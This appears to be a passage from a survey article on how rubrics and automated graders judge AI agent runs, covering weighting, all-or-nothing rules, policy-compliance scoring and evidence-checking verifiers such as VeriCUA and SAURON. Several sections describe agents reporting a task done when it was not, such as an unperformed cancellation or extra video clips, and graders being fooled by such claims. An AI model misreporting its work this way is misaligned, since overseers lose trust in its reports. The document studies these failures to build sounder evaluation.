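Dixit and Hosseini took their definition of a bundled criterion from RIFT, a taxonomy of rubric failures. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe its current nine-category version in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. Earlier work on RIFT drew on 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics. Most of the examples below are theirs, shortened.

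| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The summary is clear", with no definition of clear |
| Ungrounded verification | "Totals are correct", with no answer key for the 30 invoices |
| Non-atomic | One 10-point item for a clear, accurate, complete, concise and engaging summary |
| Missing criteria | The task asks for a subject line, but the rubric scores only tone and grammar |
| Rigid | The task is to read a data file, but the rubric demands one particular software library |
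| Redundant criteria | Separate points for "clear writing" and "clarity of prose" |
| Hackable | Points for ten advantages and ten disadvantages, relevant or not |
| Misaligned | A haiku about winter must include five academic citations |
| Miscalibrated weighting | 5 points for the right file name, 1 for the right recommendation |

Splitting a compound criterion fixes only the third of these failures, and it can add to the last if nobody reconsiders the weights.

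Aich and colleagues also tested whether software can detect the failures. They took 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and command-line tasks, introduced one type of failure at a time, and calculated 17 statistics for each damaged rubric. A simple classifier used the changes in these statistics to identify the type of failure in 75.0% of cases, excluding weighting errors. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the rubrics directly, identified it in 56.7%, although it didn't have the undamaged version for comparison.

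In their results, merging criteria raised the average relevance score per criterion, because a merged criterion covers more of the task. A system that generates rubrics automatically and optimises this average would therefore produce more compound criteria, even though they make the rubric worse.

### Weights that run backwards

The weighting problem matters most for dropped clauses. To detect it, Aich and colleagues had GPT-5.5 play five experts on each task and vote on whether each criterion was essential. They correlated the votes with the weights in the rubric. In 12 of the 60 rubrics, every criterion got the same number of "essential" votes, so there was no ranking to compare with the weights. In 10 of the remaining 48, the correlation was negative, meaning the rubric tended to give more points to the less essential criteria.

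The 10 cases are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the panel was a model and the people who wrote the rubrics may have understood the tasks better. Five votes also allow only six possible results per criterion, so a rubric with few criteria can show a negative correlation by chance. Still, the average correlation was a weak 0.195, so the weights don't closely follow the panel's view of what is essential.

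Aich and colleagues also calculated the score of a response that fails only the lowest-weighted essential criterion. The average across the 60 rubrics was 95%. Such a response would easily pass if the pass mark were 80%, even though it fails a criterion that at least three of the five simulated experts considered essential.

Splitting a compound criterion makes it easier for a response to score well while missing an essential requirement. If an essential criterion carries 10% of the points, a response that misses it keeps 90%. If the criterion is split into two equally weighted parts, a response that misses only one part keeps 95%.

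### One fatal miss under different rules

Suppose an agent has to arrange a trip to a 10 a.m. client meeting, and the rubric has ten items. In one run, it books a flight that lands at noon. In another, it saves the receipt under the wrong file name. Each run meets the other nine items.

| Scoring rule | Late flight | Wrong file name |
|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 90% | 90% |
| Average, flight worth 5 points and the rest 1 each | 64% | 93% |
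| Pass mark of 80%, equal weights | Pass | Pass |
| Pass mark of 80%, flight worth 5 points | Fail | Pass |
| Pass mark of 80%, equal weights, with a veto on the flight | Fail | Pass |
| All ten items required | Fail | Fail |

With equal weights, the two runs get the same score, although only one of them defeats the purpose of the trip. Tkachenko and colleagues give critical criteria five points and minor criteria one. Those weights separate the runs here only because the flight now carries 36% of the total. With a pass mark of 80%, missing a single item fails a run only if that item carries more than 20% of the points.

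With an 80% pass mark, missing one requirement guarantees a fail only if that requirement carries more than 20% of the score. At most four requirements can each carry that much, so a rubric with five mandatory requirements can't enforce all of them through the pass mark, whatever the weights. A 90% pass mark can enforce up to nine, but it leaves little room for minor faults elsewhere.

Splitting can also make a pass mark too lenient when it used to work. If the four clauses of the shoe order carry 25% each, a run that misses the delivery date scores 75% and fails. If someone then divides each clause into two items worth 12.5% each, the same run misses only one item, scores 87.5%, and passes under the same pass mark.

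A veto avoids this because an unmet item with a veto fails the run whatever the weights are. The remaining items can still earn partial credit. Someone has to decide in advance which items get a veto. Requiring all ten items avoids that decision, but then an error in the file name fails the run just as an error in the flight does. A single wrong rejection by the grader also fails a good run, and this becomes more likely as the number of items grows.

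### Average scores and finished tasks

Averages and all-or-nothing rules give very different scores for the same agents. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 184 tasks on a simulated personal computer, which has 17 web applications filled with a fictional user's emails, bookings and bank records. Each task has 3 to 13 rubric items, usually with unequal weights that add up to one, and the grader judges each item in a separate call. The rubric score is the total weight of the items met, and the perfect rate is the share of tasks in which the agent met every item.

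| Model | Rubric score | Perfect rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.4% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.1% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48.8% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 42.5% | 7.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 7.0% | 2.7% |

On the tasks it didn't finish, Claude Opus 4.6 earned an average of 59% of the points. The larger Qwen model scored only six points below GPT-5.4 mini on the rubric but finished fewer than half as many tasks. In many failures, the agent missed part of the task rather than doing poorly throughout. In one run, it visited nine applications but never opened the one it needed to reserve a restaurant table.

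The perfect rate is lower than the rubric score because one unmet item fails the whole task. Jang and colleagues suggest that it falls faster because failures tend to occur together in the same run, but clustering should have the opposite effect, since it leaves more of the other runs perfect. If Opus had met each item independently with a probability of 81.8%, it would have finished only about 27% of tasks, given an average rubric of 6.5 items. It finished twice as many.

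*GDP.xlsx* also records both results but ranks models by the share of attempts that meet every criterion. In one task, a user wants the codes that identify housebound patients in a medical data file. GPT-6 Astra listed three of the eight codes and gave no wrong ones. It met four of the seven criteria, so its average score was 57%, but the attempt counted as a failure in the ranking. Someone who relied on its answer would have missed the patients recorded under the other five codes.

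Average scores are especially inflated when a rubric contains prohibitions and conditional criteria, because an agent can meet them by doing nothing. In *GDP.xlsx*, an empty response would meet 263 of the 791 criteria (33%) but pass no task under the strict rule, because every rubric also requires the response to state something. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of its attempts.

### Completion under policy

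Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2025), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, use a veto for rules that a company or user imposes on top of the task. One policy requires the agent to ask before deleting a customer record. Another requires new code repositories to stay private, even if the user asks for a public one. The benchmark has 222 tasks and 646 such policies. Completion under Policy, its main measure, is

CuP = *C* × **1**[total violations = 0],

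where *C* is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, and the second factor is 1 only if the agent breaks no policy. A perfect result on the task can't compensate for even one violation.

Three agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy, so more than a third of the apparent successes involved a violation. The rate of completion without a violation fell from 18.2% on tasks with one policy to 7.1% on those with five or more. Tasks with more policies may also be harder to complete, so the policies may not explain the whole drop.

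Levy and colleagues also define a partial version, which credits a run if it passes at least one of the task's success checks and breaks no policy. This is a very lenient measure of progress, since passing one check counts as much as passing all of them.

### When every item seems to pass

A rule that requires every item still depends on what the grader can see. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, tested a checklist on runs that already had an official result from a program. A model writes the checklist from the task and the program's tests, without seeing any run. A second model reads each run's log and labels every item "yes", "no" or, if the log doesn't contain enough evidence, "abstain". The partial-credit score is the number of "yes" labels divided by the combined number of "yes" and "no" labels.

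This score is useful for comparing failed runs, which all count the same in a pass rate. Qin and colleagues studied 879 pairs of failed runs in which the agent worked with written instructions for the type of task in one run and without them in the other. The instructions raised the score by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of pairs and lowered it by more than 0.10 in 18.7%.

Because a run can score high despite missing a requirement it needs to succeed, they also report a measure called Perfect. A run achieves it if none of its items is labelled "no", so abstentions don't count against it. They tested the measure on 4,455 runs, with and without an extra "endpoint" item that records the official result itself. Perfect agreed with the official result on 97.6% of runs with the endpoint item, but only 66.4% without it.

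The first figure is almost guaranteed to be high, because the endpoint item makes every officially failed run fail the checklist too. The remaining 2.4% must be official successes in which the grader labelled some other item "no". Removing the endpoint item doesn't change those cases, so the additional disagreements (31.2%) must be official failures in which the grader didn't label any other item "no". An all-items rule based on the logs would have passed all of these failed runs, about 1,390 in total.

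Sometimes the log doesn't show what went wrong. One agent had to analyse sales data, and the log supported all nine checklist items, but the program rejected the file the agent had saved. The log-only score was 9 out of 9. Adding the official result as a tenth item made it 9 out of 10, still a high score for a failed run.

Treating every abstention as a "no" widened the average score gap between successful and failed runs from 0.338 to 0.445, with the official result included. Qin and colleagues rejected this option because it counts missing evidence as proof of failure. People who read only the logs had similar trouble distinguishing the runs. On average, they rated the progress of officially successful runs at 8.86 out of 10 and that of failed runs at 7.88.

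## Is it better to ask the grader about one requirement at a time?

A developer with a list of eight clauses can ask a grader for one verdict on the whole task, eight verdicts in one reply, or a verdict on each clause in a separate call. The table shows what each procedure involves for a trajectory of 50,000 tokens, about the average length of the coding runs in RuVerBench.

| Procedure | Calls | Verdicts | Trajectory text read (tokens) |
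|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole task | 1 | 1 | 50,000 |
| One call with a verdict for each clause | 1 | 8 | 50,000 |
| A separate call for each clause | 8 | 8 | 400,000 |

A grader that gives a single verdict doesn't have to judge each requirement, such as the delivery date, separately. In the smartphone study by Wang and colleagues, grading with a checklist of required states passed fewer failed runs than grading with a single verdict, but it rejected far more successful ones. That comparison doesn't show whether a grader should check the list in one call or several.

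### Several criteria in one call

Peng and colleagues had six models judge criteria on a fixed 20% subset of RuVerBench, first one at a time and then in groups. These are the changes in balanced accuracy, in points, on coding trajectories for five of the six models.

| Criteria per call | Seed 2.0 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.9 | −9.5 | −4.9 | −8.9 | −20.0 |
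| 3 | −11.5 | +6.6 | −19.3 | −27.8 | −25.6 |
| 4 | −15.7 | −15.4 | −23.0 | −26.0 | −31.3 |
| 5 | −25.8 | −21.7 | −35.4 | −31.6 | −19.7 |

All six models lost accuracy once a call held four or five criteria. On research reports, which are about a seventh as long, the changes ranged from −6.5 to +2.3 points and didn't grow steadily with the number of criteria per call. With four criteria per call, no model lost more than 1.9 points, and Qwen3.5-27B gained slightly at every group size.

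Some of the coding losses are suspiciously large. GLM-5.1 scored 80.8 on the full coding data, so a drop of 35.4 points from around that level would leave it no better than chance. Formatting may be part of the reason. A grouped reply had to be a valid list that repeated every criterion's identifier exactly, and Peng and colleagues assigned random verdicts to replies their software couldn't parse. They don't report how many replies this affected. The subset also contains few unmet coding criteria, so individual figures such as GPT-OSS-120B's gain of 6.6 points mean little. The evidence supports the direction of the effect at four and five criteria much better than its size.

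A fall in balanced accuracy doesn't show whether the graders became more lenient or more strict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) provides some evidence from two smaller models. Grouping criteria lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct more likely to mark a criterion as met at every position in the rubric, especially near the beginning and in the middle. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Grouping may therefore lead a weak grader to leave some requirements unenforced, and a deadline in the middle of the list would be at greater risk than one at the end. Nobody has published the same breakdown for the larger models in RuVerBench.

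### How other criteria change a verdict

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) keeps the answer, the criterion and the grader fixed and changes only the other criteria in the prompt. The grader first judges a criterion alone, then with the rest of the rubric. Other tests reorder the criteria or add some from unrelated conversations. The paper calls any resulting change in the verdict "rubric interference". These are the results for HealthBench answers, with at most ten criteria each.

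| Model | Verdicts that changed | Answers on which no verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 11.3% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.6% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.1% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.7% | 8% |

Chance explains little of this, because repeating an identical evaluation changed at most 2% of the verdicts.

For the larger models, adding one criterion to a call changed nearly as many yes-or-no verdicts as adding seven. Qwen3-32B changed 10.5% of its verdicts with two criteria per call and 11.6% with eight. The share of answers with no changed verdicts fell from 80% to 35%, mostly because eight verdicts had to match instead of two (0.884⁸ is about 0.37). The number of criteria mattered more on ResearchQA, a set of scientific answers that the models scored on a scale. Qwen3-32B's scores moved by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight.

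The paper does not report whether these changes tend to raise or lower scores. In its example, a grader scores a short answer about business ethics. Comprehension and factual support each get 3 out of 5 when scored separately, but when they are scored together, comprehension rises to 4 and factual support falls to 2.

Judging criteria together sometimes improved a grader's agreement with GPT-4.1. Qwen3-8B agreed with it on 77.3% of criteria when judging them together and 72.9% when judging them one at a time. Llama-3.1-8B also agreed more often when judging them together, while the two larger Qwen models agreed slightly less often. GPT-4.1 makes mistakes too, but these figures are a reason not to assume that the separate verdict is correct when the two differ.

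The paper's remedy, SARA, treats grading one criterion at a time as the standard. The model writes an evaluation of the whole rubric, and software splits it into one passage per criterion. A slowly updated copy of the model then processes each passage with only that criterion in its prompt. Training moves the model's word probabilities towards the copy's and needs no human labels.

On ResearchQA, SARA raised the share of answers with no score changes from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B. On HealthBench, the share rose from 22% to 34% for the same model and stayed at 36% for Qwen3-32B. The training seems to reduce the influence of one criterion's analysis on the next. In ten sample evaluations, Qwen3-14B's passage on the second criterion placed 17% of the model's attention (the weight it places on each piece of text) on the passage about the first criterion before training, and 5% after.

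SARA worked less well on models that reason at length before answering, as many current graders do. When Qwen3-14B reasoned this way, its share of unchanged answers on ResearchQA rose only from 22% to 29%, compared with 23% to 52% in its ordinary mode. More consistent verdicts also weren't always more accurate. After training, Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1 on 73.1% of HealthBench criteria, down from 77.3%.

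### Short texts and the cost of separate calls

On short texts, grading the whole rubric at once can be as accurate as grading each criterion in a separate call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared the two procedures using three inexpensive models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion. The texts came from nine human-labeled sets, including learner essays, dialogues and chemistry answers.

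Grading the whole rubric at once and grading one requirement at a time were equivalent to within five points in 16 of 27 comparisons, which covered three models on nine sets. Another seven comparisons were inconclusive, and four showed a clear difference. Grading the whole rubric at once raised the accuracy of Luna and Gemini on learner essays by about six points. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to everyday questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on chatbot replies. Without the essays, the overall differences were between −0.7 and +1.2 points, and none was clearly distinguishable from zero.

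Luna gave different verdicts under the two procedures on 24.3% of the pairs, Gemini on 11.6% and DeepSeek on 22.6%. When the researchers repeated identical whole-rubric requests on a tenth of the texts, 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of the verdicts changed, respectively. Judging criteria together therefore had an effect beyond chance, as in the interference study, but it corrected about as many verdicts as it made wrong.

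Separate calls were also less expensive than their number suggests.

| Model | Separate calls | Whole rubric at once | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | 1.2 |

Grading each criterion in a separate call took 4.9 times as many requests as grading the whole rubric at once, but cost at most 1.8 times as much. Most of the money went to the models' reasoning and explanations, which they produce for each criterion either way. DeepSeek's cost ratio may be low partly because its whole-rubric requests went to more expensive providers.

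When the trajectory is long, nearly all of the cost comes from reading it. At Luna's price of $0.20 per million tokens, reading 50,000 tokens costs one cent, while Luna's average reply in the separate calls cost about 0.02 cents. Eight separate calls would therefore cost nearly eight times as much as one. Providers reduce the cost by storing the opening of a prompt and charging less when a later request begins with the same text. The study's figures imply that Luna's stored text costs about a tenth of the normal price, so the eight readings would cost about two cents instead of eight.

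The saving depends on putting the trajectory before the criterion in the prompt, as RuVerBench's coding prompt does. The software in the short-text study put the criterion first, so almost all of the reused input was the fixed instructions, and nearly every time Luna reread a text, that text was billed at full price.

### Graders that share their errors

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* suggests that a developer may gain little by instead spending the money on verdicts from several models. Besides the three language models, it tested two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. The researchers took the 84 wrong answers in which one decision model, Jev, was most confident, 12 from each of seven sets. Of the language models' 252 verdicts on the same cases, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. About half would have done so if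 the errors had been independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, 86.5% of the verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 47.9% expected if the errors had been independent.

Having the graders vote didn't correct these shared errors. When the three language models graded whole rubrics, their median verdict was less accurate than the best single grader's on each of the nine sets, by up to 14.7 points. Using separate calls, more reasoning or more expensive models didn't make the vote clearly better than the best single grader either.

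These results seem to conflict with RuVerBench, where three leading models seldom made the same errors. But most of the short texts were rated on a scale, for qualities such as coherence, and the language models tended to give lower ratings than people did. Equally severe graders will often give the same wrong score. Also, where several people had rated the text, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on cases where those people disagreed. RuVerBench's criteria have yes-or-no answers that people could reproduce, so votes from different models may be more useful there. A second vote helps with a dropped clause only if the second grader notices the clause.

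### Browser Use's change of mind

Browser Use, a company that builds browser agents, at first rejected rubrics. Yue (2026) reports in *Browser Agent Benchmark* that models scoring against a rubric gave middling scores to successes and failures alike, so the company asked for a true-or-false verdict instead. Yue adds in *How we built scalable evaluation infrastructure for AI web agents* that complex rubrics made the grader indecisive. The true-or-false grader, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people on 87% of 200 hand-labelled runs. Yue gives no matching figure for the rubrics, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

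The objection applies to scores with a middle range, which a list of yes-or-no verdicts doesn't have. Browser Use also prompted its grader to break the task into key points before giving a verdict. The grader disagreed with people on partial successes and technicalities, where one would expect to find dropped requirements. Yue notes that the errors went in both directions, so repeated runs should average them out. Averaging helps the overall success rate but doesn't correct the verdict on any one run.

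The company later found that its results depended heavily on the grader. In *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*, Zunic describes giving the same 104 finished runs to 11 graders. They disagreed on 47 runs, and their pass rates ranged from 62.5% to 83.7%. Giving a grader the whole trajectory in a single call had worked at first but failed when runs grew to hundreds of steps. In Zunic's example, the user wants listings under $2,000, but at step 34 of 160 the agent sets the filter to $20,000, and every later step looks correct.

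Browser Use then replaced pass or fail with a score from 0 to 100. Across four gradings of the same runs, the overall result varied by half a point with scores and by 20 points with pass or fail. But Zunic says the method makes grading consistent, not correct. A grader that overlooks the price filter every time could still give consistent results.

The company also takes the median of three graders' scores, which can hide an unmet requirement. If two graders award 96 and 98, and the third notices that the filter is wrong and awards 10, the median is 96. Zunic accepts that the company misses a few real faults this way.

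Browser Use has since returned to rubrics, in a different form. Yue's *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use* describes rubrics in which each item checks one thing. The grader marks each item as met, violated or not applicable and cites the step that proves it, and software adds up the weights. When two gradings of the same run disagreed on an item, the company had a model reword the item. Two rounds of rewording removed 84% of the reversals between "met" and "violated". After the company dropped the tasks that still caused problems, fewer than 1% of verdicts changed on regrading. Browser Use's *Best model for browser agents* (2026) applies a weighted rubric to 180 long tasks.

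So the company no longer follows its own early advice. Its experience suggests that narrow items with definite answers work better than vague scores, but provides little evidence about whether each item needs a separate call.

### Does length explain the disagreement?

The effect of grouping criteria seems to grow with the length of the material.

| Material | Length | Change when one call covers several criteria |
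|---|---|---|
| Essays, dialogues and short answers | At most 1,114 words where graders used a scale | No overall loss |
| Research reports | 7,100 tokens on average | −6.5 to +2.3 points |
| Coding trajectories | 49,400 tokens on average | Mostly losses of more than 10 points |

The length of the graded work may cause the difference. A grader that judges an essay's grammar and vocabulary can base both verdicts on the same few paragraphs. In a long trajectory, each criterion may depend on a different step, so a grader that covers every criterion in one reply has to do several separate searches. Peng and colleagues explain their coding results similarly.

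But these materials differ in more than length. Many coding criteria cover what the agent did throughout the run, such as whether it read every file before editing it, and would be hard to check even in a short trajectory. The studies also used different models and reply formats. RuVerBench did use the same six models for reports and trajectories, but with different prompts and criteria.

None of these studies varied run length alone. A direct test would take short runs with known verdicts, lengthen them with steps that don't affect the verdicts, and have the same grader judge the criteria separately and together at each length. If length is the cause, the accuracy lost by grouping criteria should grow as the runs get longer. If the loss stays the same, the kind of criterion or the reply format is a more likely cause.

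## Can a grader collect evidence for each requirement and insist on all of them?

Asking about the delivery date in a separate call helps little if the grader never opens the page that shows the date, or if it can ignore the answer when it later gives an overall verdict. In 2026, several research groups built graders that search for evidence on each requirement, and some of these graders leave the final verdict to a fixed program. The clearest example for computer-use agents is *VeriCUA*, which researchers at Google and the University of Hong Kong published in October 2026. It is designed to pass a run only if it has confirmed every mandatory requirement.

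### From inspection to verdict

The VeriCUA grader runs after the agent has stopped. Suppose the agent had to save a note with a given title and text on an Android phone. The grader first inspects the phone to find out which apps are installed, where they keep their files and how their databases are organised. It writes a rubric after this inspection because the rubric might otherwise refer to files or buttons that the app doesn't have.

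The rubric marks each requirement as hard or soft. A hard requirement must follow from the user's instruction, while a soft one is only an additional check. Here, the hard requirements are that a note with the right title exists and that it contains the right text. The app's notes folder is only a place to look, and the prompt forbids the model from making it a requirement.

For each hard requirement, the model writes two checks, using different sources if possible. A check can read the screen or use code to read files, databases and settings, but it can't change anything on the phone. A program runs the checks and gives each requirement a status.

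- A requirement is met if at least one check of stored data, such as a file, confirms it.
- It is unmet if two separate checks contradict it.
- Otherwise it is unknown.

VeriCUA passes a run if every hard requirement is met, fails it if any is unmet, and abstains if some are unknown and none is unmet. Meeting soft requirements can't make up for failing a hard one. Ordinary code applies this rule, so no model can dismiss an unmet requirement as unimportant at the end, as can happen in the Universal Verifier's last step. But a model still writes the rubric, and the rule can't enforce a requirement that the model leaves out or marks as soft.

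When VeriCUA has only a recording, it searches the screenshots and action log up to three times for both supporting and contradicting evidence. A requirement counts as met only if every completed search supports it. If the searches don't settle the run, as happened on 23% of the recorded WebArena runs, VeriCUA falls back on a single-pass verdict the model gave before the searches. The all-or-nothing rule doesn't apply to these runs, since the fallback can pass a run while a hard requirement is still unknown.

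### Why the agent's word is not enough

VeriCUA sorts evidence into two classes. "Asserted" evidence includes the agent's closing message and, when checking whether an action worked, any screenshot from before that action. "Attested" evidence includes a later screenshot or the contents of a file. VeriCUA can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but not to mark a requirement as met.

As in Mohammadi's experiment, an agent's message can be the same whether or not its action worked. For example, an agent can write that it cancelled a booking without cancelling it, and only the database shows whether it did. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes graders for agent tasks, follows this reasoning.

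The program that runs VeriCUA's checks also assigns the evidence classes, so the grading model can't relabel a claim as an observation. The program rejects any finding that cites a check that never ran. If the task was to answer a question, the program supplies the submitted answer for examination, and other evidence has to show whether it is right.

In one AndroidWorld task, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported that it was done. A grader that looked only at the final screenshot passed the run, as did a script that a model had written for the task. The final screen may not show how many clips exist, and a script that only looks for a new video would find one. VeriCUA, a third grader, read the phone's media store, found the extra clips and rejected the run. Its prompt treats counts as exact, so "take one video" requires exactly one new video rather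 than at least one.

Some users wouldn't mind two spare clips, but a grader that never counts the clips can't enforce the number even when it is binding.

### Fewer false passes, at the price of abstentions

The developers compared VeriCUA with a single-pass grader on live Android phones, desktop tasks from OSWorld, and scientific software from ScienceBoard. Both graders used Gemini 3 Flash, and an abstention counted as a failure.

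| | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures passed, single-pass grader | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| Failures passed, VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| Successes not passed, single-pass grader | 30.3% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Successes not passed, VeriCUA | 12.1% | 28.7% | 40.0% |
| Runs on which VeriCUA abstained | 18% | 22% | 30% |

Counting abstentions as failures lowers VeriCUA's false positive rate, because failed runs that it didn't decide count as correct rejections. Based on the published figures, it abstained on about 79 of 361 OSWorld runs, roughly 37 of which were failures. It passed 28 of the other 164 failures, a false positive rate of 17%. The same calculation gives about 9% on AndroidWorld and 8% on ScienceBoard. These rates are still well below the single-pass grader's, but the runs that VeriCUA decided may have been easier.

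VeriCUA didn't pass 46 successful OSWorld runs. It declared only about 4 of them to be failures and abstained on the rest, either because it couldn't confirm a requirement or because its repeated attempts gave different results.

The single-pass grader was a weak baseline because it received only the instruction and the final screenshot and gave a one-word answer. The AndroidWorld comparison is also small, because the other published figures imply that VeriCUA passed 3 of 41 failed attempts and the single-pass grader passed 6. On OSWorld, the labels came from the official script, which the developers estimate was wrong about some 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false passes. Correct labels would lower VeriCUA's false-pass rate considerably, and probably the single-pass grader's too.

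On recordings, the benefit is mostly limited to hard runs. VeriCUA was 87.2% accurate on the full OSReward collection, while a single call to the same model with OSReward's own prompt was 87.0% accurate. On the hardest 284 runs, the figures were 70.4% and 57.0%. VeriCUA used about 350,000 tokens per recording, roughly ten times the combined total for three simpler graders. That may be justified for difficult runs that will serve as training data.

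### What the all-or-nothing rule costs

The risk that an all-or-nothing rule rejects a good run grows with the number of requirements, and simple arithmetic shows how fast. Suppose a grader recognises a met clause with probability *s* and wrongly passes an unmet one with probability *e*, and suppose its errors are independent. For a task with *n* clauses, it passes a true success with probability *s*ⁿ and a near miss with probability *e* × *s*ⁿ⁻¹. With *s* = 0.95, *e* = 0.10 and eight clauses, this gives

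true success: 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

near miss: 0.10 × 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.07.

A grader that correctly passes 95% of met clauses therefore rejects a third of the runs that met every clause. To pass 95% of true successes, it would have to pass 99.4% of met clauses. Long rubrics make this worse. Dücker and colleagues' banking rubrics have about 100 criteria each, and Gandalf with GPT-5.4 wrongly failed 9.5% of the criteria that were met. If those errors were independent, it would almost never pass every criterion of a perfect run.

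The rule also does little to help the grader find the missing clause. The near-miss rate drops from 10% to 7% only because the grader sometimes rejects one of the seven clauses that the agent did meet. Adding clauses lowers the pass rates of both near misses and successes, but the ratio between them stays at *e* to *s*, about 1 to 9.5. To reject more near misses without also rejecting more successes, a developer has to lower *e*, which usually requires better evidence about each clause.

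Relaxing the rule is still risky. If the same grader allowed one unconfirmed clause per run, it would pass 94% of true successes but also 72% of near misses.

In the earlier example of 100 runs, the strict version would pass about 27 of the 40 successes, 1 of the 20 near misses and almost none of the bad failures. Its accuracy would be 85%, compared with 90% for the grader in that example, but its precision would be 95% instead of 80%. Someone selecting training data might prefer it, but it would understate the agent's success rate on a benchmark.

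A second check of each clause changes these figures, and the direction depends on how the grader combines the two.

| How the grader confirms a clause | True successes passed | Near misses passed |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 66% | 7% |
| Two checks, and both must confirm it | 44% | 0.5% |
| Two checks, and either may confirm it | 98% | 19% |

VeriCUA's rule for live machines resembles the last row, since one confirmation from stored data is enough. Its rule for recordings resembles the middle row.

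Real errors are seldom independent. If a grader can't open the order page, it may fail to confirm the price, the size and the delivery date together. Under an all-or-nothing rule, errors that fall on the same run fail fewer true successes than the same number spread across several runs, because one missed clause fails a run as surely as five. If the grader recognises either all eight met clauses or none, 95% of true successes pass, compared with 60% if no two errors fall on the same run. The pass rate for near misses can also rise, but not above 10%, because the grader still has to accept the unmet clause.

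Correlation between two checks of the same clause, however, makes the second check less useful. If both always make the same mistakes, requiring both to pass rejects no more near misses than requiring one. VeriCUA's results suggest that this happens. On AndroidWorld, repeating the same kind of inspection improved agreement with the official labels only modestly, while adding a pass that looked at screenshots and image files raised agreement to 87%.

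### Checking each claim against its source

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a grader for personal-assistant agents that separates the search for evidence from the decision to believe it. In one task, the agent had to update a spending report, and a criterion required the Amazon total saved in the report to match the account data. One model call found $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the data the agent had retrieved, and submitted each finding as a claim with a pointer to its source.

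A separate component then retrieves the source and tests the claim. It compares exact values mechanically and sends claims that need interpretation to another model call, which receives only the claim and the cited passage. SAURON marks a criterion as met only if verified claims support it, and as unmet if the budget runs out first.

To catch criteria that are only partly met, SAURON makes a further call when a criterion contains a word such as "all" or "every". This call checks whether the evidence covers the whole set or only part of it. By default, it runs only when SAURON is judging eight or more criteria together.

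On 2,586 criteria with human labels, SAURON reached an F1 of 0.96 at detecting unmet criteria, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf using the same model. In a second test, Sanayei and colleagues made 637 pairs, each with one faulty case and one clean case. SAURON detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean cases. Gandalf detected 74% and raised false alarms on 7%, even when it received the full trajectory.

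SAURON's remaining errors mostly come from reading criteria too strictly, not from dropping clauses. In 48 of its 65 disagreements with people, it read the criterion more strictly than they did, and 34 of those 48 concerned literal wording or a single part of the criterion. It accepted something under a looser reading than people had used in only 6 cases. In one of the stricter readings, a report had to give the next billing date as May 22, 2026, and SAURON rejected "next billing May 22" because the year was missing. It is debatable who was wrong there, because if the year was required, the people dropped a clause.

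SAURON grades each criterion but not the whole task, so wrongly rejecting one criterion doesn't fail the task, as it would under an all-or-nothing rule. It rejected 44 of the roughly 1,800 criteria that people had marked as met, or 2.4%. Episodes average 26 criteria, so if its errors were independent, it would accept all 26 in only about 53% of the episodes in which people had marked every one as met.

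### Quotations, fixed code and staged situations

In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to essays, summaries and other texts. Their system, RULERS, turns a rubric into a fixed checklist and uses it for every text. The model must cite evidence for its verdicts, and where possible, a program checks that the cited passage appears in the text.

A genuine quotation doesn't prove that a criterion is fully met. In the ibuprofen example, the sentence telling the patient to stop taking the drug is real, but it doesn't explain why. RULERS can record this, because it scores each item 0, 1 or 2 for absent, partly present or clearly present. But it then averages the items and adjusts the result to match the scores people typically give, so an answer that misses something essential loses only a few points.

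The final rule in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to VeriCUA's. One model call turns the task into "must" and "should" conditions without seeing the agent's answer, actions or files, so the agent can't narrow the task to "the supplied tests pass". Another call looks for a result that would satisfy every condition and still fail the task, and for a correct result that the list would reject. Fixed code then computes the verdict, and a run can't pass on the evidence of its own record alone.

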